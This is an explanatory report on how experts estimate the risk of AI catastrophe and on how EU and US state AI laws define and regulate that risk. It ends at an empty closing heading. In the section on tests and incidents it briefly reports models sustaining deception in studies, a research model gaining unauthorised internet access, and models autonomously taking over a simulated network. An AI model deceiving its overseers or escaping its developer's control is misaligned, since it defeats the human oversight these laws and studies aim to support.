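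AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and, according to its *FAQ*, randomly assigned them different versions of its questions. Some researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely.

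The newest figures come from the survey by Saeri and colleagues and from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every few weeks or months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The table gives medians, except that Saeri and colleagues report an average.

| Group and date | Outcome | Estimate |
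|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.1%, later 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse from AI by 2100 | 25%, later 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 5% |
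| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities, without new precautions | 21.5% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

One of the highest estimates is for the mildest outcome. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused over $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is fairly easy to meet. The panel's median expert gives a one-in-four chance that, if AI progress is rapid, Americans will report at least $93 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031.

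On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks in the survey more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and gave all 24 more than a 5% chance even with pragmatic precautions. The risks overlap a great deal, so it would be a mistake to combine these estimates as if they were independent. At 5% each, that would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real events.

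The 2026 panel's figures for the risk by 2100 depend on how fast AI progresses, with 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress. Combining them into a single number requires assuming a probability of rapid progress. If that probability is 25%, and progress is otherwise slow, the risk is roughly 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If it is 75%, the risk is roughly 8%.

The Forecasting Research Institute once mistakenly reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, and it corrected its announcement after readers objected.

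The wording of a question can matter even more. The blogger titotal describes an experiment that accompanied the 2022 tournament in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

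Experts who have thought about AI for years are probably less easily swayed, but the experiment did not include them. Until someone tests them, a legislator should be wary of an argument that depends on the difference between 1% and 5%.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

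Later forecasts of mathematical progress were also too cautious. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% for 2026. In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, with the help of AI.

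These mistakes do not show that the estimates of catastrophe are too low, because people who underestimate what AI can do may still overestimate how much harm it will cause. The tournament's participants were also too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and their views about long-term risk, so these results give governments little reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the others. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat a simple extension of past trends, a method that can't be used for AI catastrophe because there is no past trend to extend.

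### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, make the fullest case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record, and that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI.

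A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither shows whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent machine. Even plentiful data may not help with extreme events. For example, titotal extended a trend fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to estimate the probability of an attack that kills everyone, and got 3 in a billion over 50 years. But the trend held only over a thousandfold range of deaths, and titotal had to extend it by a further factor of about ten million.

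Astronomers can use theory to estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how an impact's energy relates to its frequency. There is no tested theory of this kind for AI, because the danger depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies respond.

A forecaster without data or a theory might still ask for trust on the basis of past success. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other is just as good, but never gives an answer below 1%, and so would call a one-in-a-million risk 1%. If the events they forecast are spread evenly between impossible and certain, only about 1% of them reveal the difference. On those events the better forecaster's advantage is about 0.01 on a standard scoring rule, so the average advantage over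 all events is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Luck affects the scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably, and around a trillion under another common scoring rule.

This result depends heavily on the mixture of events. Suppose the second forecaster answers only questions about one-in-a-million events and gives each a 1% chance. After 300 questions, they should expect about three of the events to have happened. Almost certainly none will have, an outcome that would have only a 5% chance if the 1% estimates were right. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose someone who habitually exaggerates small risks, but they could not show whether someone who judges earthquakes and plane crashes well is also good at judging AI.

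Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose a higher number.

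Their last, political objection is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count a probability estimate that nobody can justify as such a belief. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

### Why doubt does not favour inaction

A government that does nothing has also made a judgement about the risk. If it rejects the €0.2 billion law from the earlier cost-benefit example as too expensive, it is acting as if the probability of disaster is below the law's break-even point of about 0.04%.

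Nor does a government need a precise estimate if every credible one leads to the same decision. Suppose that experts' estimates for the €1,800 billion disaster in that example ranged from 0.1% to 25%, like the opening estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group in 2023. If each measure removes a quarter of the risk, the range has these consequences:

| Measure | Break-even probability | Is it justified? |
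|---|---|---|
| €0.2 billion law | 0.04% | Yes, at every estimate |
| €20 billion programme | 4.4% | Only if the more worried experts are right |
| €180 billion reordering | 40% | No, at any estimate |

A 250-fold disagreement about the risk therefore does not affect whether the cheapest or the most expensive measure is justified, but it matters a great deal for the programme in between. If the disaster were much worse, all three thresholds would fall and the disagreement would matter for different measures.

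One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the danger of extinction, they cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader accepted that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, and added that they should also be helpful if it is high.

Another reader raised a harder problem. The break-even formula needs the probability of disaster without the measure, which is difficult to define for AI. It is easy to define for an asteroid, because people do not create the threat. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. An expert who says "5%" may be assuming a great deal of future safety work or very little. If the estimate already assumes that governments will pass strict laws, it is too low to use when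 deciding whether to pass them.

People can at least see changes of opinion when estimates are numerical. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the collective estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Ford's advisers on swine flu had not stated an estimate that they could lower when no new cases appeared. A published estimate for AI would be easier to revise, even if the first one was little more than a guess.

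Narayanan and Kapoor's critique is most persuasive against measures such as a ban on freely downloadable models, which would impose large losses on particular companies and users on the basis of a disputed estimate. It is much less persuasive against a cheap reporting law that would be worthwhile even if the sceptics were right.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Part of the disagreement may come from asking experts for a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Randomness is knowing what is on every face of a die but not which face will come up, while ignorance is not knowing what is on the faces. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance.

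Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides. One has a star and the other two are blank. There are three reasonable answers to the question of whether a star will come up:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. Only one side in six definitely has one, so belief is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so plausibility is 4/6.
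- Probability, estimated from the sides already seen, is 1/3.

An expert on AI can divide an opinion in the same way, into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which together add up to 100%. Lohn then calculates

probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against).

Very different opinions can produce the concerned group's 25%.

| Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
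|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The first expert knows a lot and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but quite possible, while the second knows almost nothing and cannot rule one out. New research would probably change the second expert's estimate far more, so a government that relies on the second expert has a better reason, based on option value, to pay for research before passing an expensive law.

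The sceptics and the concerned group might agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. If both put that evidence at 0.05%, the sceptics could arrive at a probability of 0.1% because they see a lot of evidence against a catastrophe, and the concerned group at 25% because they see hardly any. Lohn does not claim that the two groups reasoned this way, since nobody asked them the necessary questions.

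The method has serious weaknesses. If an expert has a tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, the formula gives a probability of 100%. The rules for combining experts' opinions can also produce very different answers. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, it can be as low as 3% or 4%. Lohn acknowledges these problems and recommends the method mainly for communication, not for getting more accurate numbers.

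Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. This would take little effort and be useful. Plausibility, which is high when there is little evidence against a catastrophe, could mislead them on its own because it is close to 100% for any danger that nobody understands. Lohn thinks high plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy, but they are a better argument for research than for a ban. Belief, which measures the evidence for a catastrophe, is closer to what the European judges looked for in the antibiotics case, where the Council won because it had evidence of a mechanism.

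### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Experts also cannot assign a probability to a danger nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this a deeper problem than missing probabilities. They propose that one group invent detailed disaster scenarios while another estimates their likelihood and the resulting losses.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme requires insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. One scenario describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of explosive, the radioactive substance caesium-137 and a light wind from the south-west. The insurers use these details to work out which buildings and workers the attack would affect.

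For AI, an agency would write a similar scenario and send it to experienced underwriters, who price risks for insurers. They would estimate its probability and losses, taking into account any real incidents in the meantime. The agency would combine their answers into an updated estimate, publish it with the scenario, and repeat the process with a new scenario. In an example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars.

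Their mathematical model supports keeping the people who write risk scenarios independent of the underwriters who assess them. People who have spent months making a disaster believable are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. Juijn and colleagues wrote the Europe 2031 scenario, but nobody did the underwriters' assessment. An independent group could still estimate, for example, the chance that the US government would ration frontier AI and how much European companies would lose.

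The terrorism programme is only a partial precedent, however, because insurers mainly estimate losses for it, not probabilities. Losses are easier to estimate because insurers know what the buildings they cover are worth, but they have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else. Any scenario this detailed is also extremely unlikely, so a government would have to add up the probabilities of a great many scenarios without counting the same danger twice. The method would probably be more useful for finding weaknesses and estimating damage than for deciding whether the total risk is 0.1% or 10%.

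### What tests and incidents have established

Since 2024, researchers have measured some things that forecasters previously had to guess, and the clearest results concern hacking. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. In April, a model had only just beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. The December test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access. Even so, the results show that AI can carry out a long and difficult attack without human help.

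The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Both studies used older models, so neither shows what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

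Researchers have also observed behaviour that would matter if people lost control of AI. Lohn cites one study in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. At least one relevant incident has occurred outside such tests. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused the training of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

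Whether these facts could lead to a catastrophe still depends on several judgements. A model that defeats an undefended test network might fail against a power company whose staff are fighting back, and if it succeeded, engineers might restore power within hours. A model that deceives researchers in an experiment might not pursue a hidden aim for months or be able to resist shutdown. Nobody knows how far generals would follow an AI system's advice in a real crisis. Forecasters in the 2026 panel also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

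Forecasters agree much more about those smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. By contrast, in the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The forecasts therefore give firmer support to laws meant to prevent serious accidents and cyberattacks than to laws justified by the danger of extinction.

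### Evidence for the dependence scenario

Europe's possible dependence on foreign AI should be easier to forecast than human extinction because it involves more familiar events. pmanen's argument omits the step in which somebody withholds the best model from Europe. Events in 2026 already provide some evidence on that step and on the argument's conditions.

The evidence is strongest on withholding access to AI models, because in June the United States barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order also applied to Mythos 5 and covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The US Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert.

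Anthropic responded by disabling the models for all its customers, including Americans. A long ban of this kind would hurt the United States, which makes it less likely. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If they build such controls, Washington could cut off Europeans without cutting off Americans, and could keep a ban going longer.

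There is much less evidence that losing the best model would devastate an economy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, but calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The best model is useful, but a country's economy probably doesn't depend on access to it today. That could change quickly if companies reorganise their work around AI.

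Anthropic's rivals are fairly close behind. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo, a model anyone can download, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, beat Ergo on two other coding tests. No government can recall such a model once Europeans have copies, although those users would still need enough computing power to run it.

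A short delay can be a large disadvantage when progress is fast. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a rival six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. The effect on an economy depends on how many valuable jobs require the longer tasks.

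This pace also weakens the assumption that AI will stop short of superintelligence. METR's figure rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider forecasts of such milestones more useful than forecasts of extinction, because people can soon check them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts of METR's measure, which people will be able to check in this way.

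The conditions also affect one another. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say that the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A US government determined to keep its best models from Europe might also tighten its chip controls, and so widen the gap between American models and their rivals.

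Ignoring such links can lead to large errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, but titotal points out that a candidate who survives the early stages is usually more likely to survive the later ones.

New evidence about one condition may also change the total less than people expect. In the invented example from the start of the dispute, a 60% chance that somebody withholds the best model gave a total of 8.4%. If the events of June 2026 persuaded someone to raise that 60% to 90% and leave the other figures alone, the total would rise only to 12.6%. The 50% chance that AI reaches the point of devastating economies without the best model limits the total much more, and that figure is still mostly a guess.

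## What standard of risk have AI laws used?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not specify how probable a catastrophe must be before their rules apply. They contain exact figures for computing power, and the American laws add figures for revenue, deaths and damage, but they describe likelihood in words such as "foreseeable" and "material".

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. Multiplying the two would give an expected loss, but the Act does not require this calculation.

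Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI. It bans a few and regulates "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". A systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread widely and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, security, rights or society as a whole.

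"Foreseeable" is a much lower standard than "probable". A fire in any particular house is foreseeable, which is why people buy smoke alarms, but most houses never burn down.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Commission does not first have to show that the model is likely to hurt anyone, so the most advanced models would be covered even if all of them were harmless.

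The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. That figure still stands in the July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 51*. Engineers usually estimate the total as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would be just over the line:

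6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵.

Legislators could not measure the probability that a model would cause a disaster, so they set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train it. Models trained with more computation are usually more capable, and *Recital 110* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross the threshold, and a regulator can check the calculation afterwards. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold should capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

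Computation is an imprecise measure of a model's danger. A better training method can produce the same capability with less computation, and a small model built for biology may be more dangerous than a large one built for conversation. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, therefore treats the figure as an initial threshold for officials to adjust and supplement with tests of capability. A developer can also contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so the threshold mainly determines who has to produce the evidence.

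### How developers accept or reject a risk

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides a method. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

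A company that signs the safety chapter starts by identifying risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. It must also look for other risks.

The company then tests the model, traces how the model could lead to each harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It can express the estimate as a percentage or in words, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. An estimate in words is easier to produce but has the weaknesses Cox found in risk grids.

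The company decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers it defined in advance, mainly by capability. One tier might begin where a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, or else restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it.

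Under the code, the developer sets the threshold that can stop a release. The Commission can challenge a poor justification for that threshold, but it has no official number to compare the threshold with. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply with the code.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The main change delayed the rules on high-risk systems. Legislators said that the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were behind schedule, but did not argue that the dangers had become smaller.

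The omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff in using AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component and gave the Commission's AI Office more powers, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table combines the omnibus's new dates with the earlier ones in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

| Date | What takes effect |
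|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; watermarking by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing |
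| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

The duties on general-purpose models kept their original schedule, as Tech Jacks Solutions reported when negotiators reached a deal in May. By December 2026, the rules on systemic risk apply but those on hiring software do not. Nobody has observed the worst harms that the systemic-risk rules cover, whereas researchers can count how often hiring software treats similar applicants differently. Legislators would have reversed the order if they had put the best-documented harms first. Much of the difference is probably administrative, because one office can supervise a few model developers more easily than 27 countries can supervise thousands of companies.

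The standard for the new bans is fairly demanding. A provider may not sell a system intended to make the forbidden images. If the system has another purpose, the ban applies only when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An investigator can check whether the outcome is reproducible by trying to produce the images again, but nobody could show that way that a model will cause a catastrophe.

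An older ban in the Act, on manipulative AI, also has a high standard. It applies when the manipulation causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

American legislators first tried a stricter rule for frontier models. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and would have barred them from releasing it if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

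"Unreasonable" comes from the law of negligence, where it can work much like the break-even formula. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested that people are careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. If a $20 million safeguard would reduce the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would prevent an expected loss of $50 million, so omitting it would be unreasonable. American judges do not always reason this way, but SB 1047 would have allowed them to find a risk unreasonable at a small probability if the harm was large.

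Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". It also quotes a letter to Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. But Newsom also wrote in the veto message that California should not wait for a disaster before acting. One of his main objections was that the bill focused on the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

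Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, put those ideas into a new bill, SB 53 (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, making it the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

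### One definition in three states

New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The model must have done at least one of these things:

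- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The limits for deaths and damage are roughly similar. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million for 2021, which puts 51 deaths at about $600 million. New York does not count a fall in share prices as damage.

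California and New York did not define "foreseeable" or "material". An Illinois bill refers instead to a "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk, which sounds slightly easier to satisfy. Judges might borrow the meaning of "material" from securities law, which bars companies from misleading investors about material facts. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude. Under that test, a small chance of a very large disaster would be material.

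The states set the minimum harm so low that their laws do not depend on the disputed estimates of extinction. A legislator who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely could still support these laws, since the typical forecaster in the 2026 panel thought a much smaller AI disaster was more likely than not by 2050.

### What the three laws require

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main differences between the laws.

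| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

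If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, developers in all three states have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. As in Europe, the company chooses its own threshold, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own rules. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The AI Act allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

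The first version of New York's AI law was stricter. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of harming 100 or more people or causing $1 billion of damage. It also came closer to requiring that harm be likely, because it would have held a developer responsible for someone's misuse of a model only if the misuse was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

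Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law has no such bar on releases. It also drops the "probable consequence" test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York thus eased both the duties and the test of likelihood, as pmanen's reasoning would suggest. However, the deleted test was narrower than pmanen's because it concerned how likely a user was to misuse the model, not how likely a catastrophe was.

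### Proposals in Washington and London

The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order setting up a government review of new frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

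The FRONTIER Act's duties are modest, but its definition of a critical incident may be important. A version in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* counts any loss of control of a model and any theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work). Under the state laws, these count only if somebody dies or is injured, although a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk also counts. A company might not have to tell California about a loss of control that harmed nobody. Nuclear engineers learn much from failures that hurt nobody, and a regulator that hears only about injuries will have very little data on rare disasters.

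Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026).

The British government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not published a bill. Its AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models, and developers give it access voluntarily. Britain has not proposed a licence for frontier models or a numerical limit on their risk.

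### Do heavier measures need stronger evidence?

This table lists measures roughly from lightest to heaviest, although a ban on one practice can burden developers less than requiring a licence for every advanced model.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of danger that it requires or its sponsors offer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports (California, New York) | Law | "Concern" that advanced AI "could" have catastrophic capabilities |
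| Annual outside audits (Illinois) | Law, from 2028 | The same definition of risk; a sponsor said the harms are not theoretical |
| Testing and reducing systemic risk (AI Act) | In force | High capability, presumed from computing power |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent (AI Act) | In force | The images are intended, or foreseeable and reproducible |
| Ban on manipulative AI (AI Act) | In force | Significant harm that has happened or is "reasonably likely" |
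| No release of models with "unreasonable risk" (SB 1047, first RAISE bill) | Vetoed; replaced | A judgement about each model |
| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | Proposed | A government evaluation of each model |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Sanders calls AI a "national emergency" |

Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel when the governor signed it, according to the Daily Herald. Audits were the only duty for which Illinois needed a stronger case than the states that legislated before it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that campaigners had also wanted audits in California and New York, but they were dropped in both states. Illinois adopted them under the same definition of risk as the other two states, so it did not require more evidence for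 the heavier duty.

The European bans fit pmanen's view better because they forbid something outright and apply to harms that an investigator can observe or reproduce. The proposed ban on superintelligence would be far more drastic, and it concerns systems that do not exist, so its supporters have to rely on the size of the possible loss. The break-even formula permits that argument, but it still requires some estimate of how likely the loss is and how far the ban would reduce it.

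None of these measures aims to reduce Europe's dependence on American AI. A supporter of rebuilding the European economy can cite them as evidence that governments legislate on foreseeable risks, but they provide no precedent for spending on the scale that rebuilding would require.

### Should governments wait for evidence?

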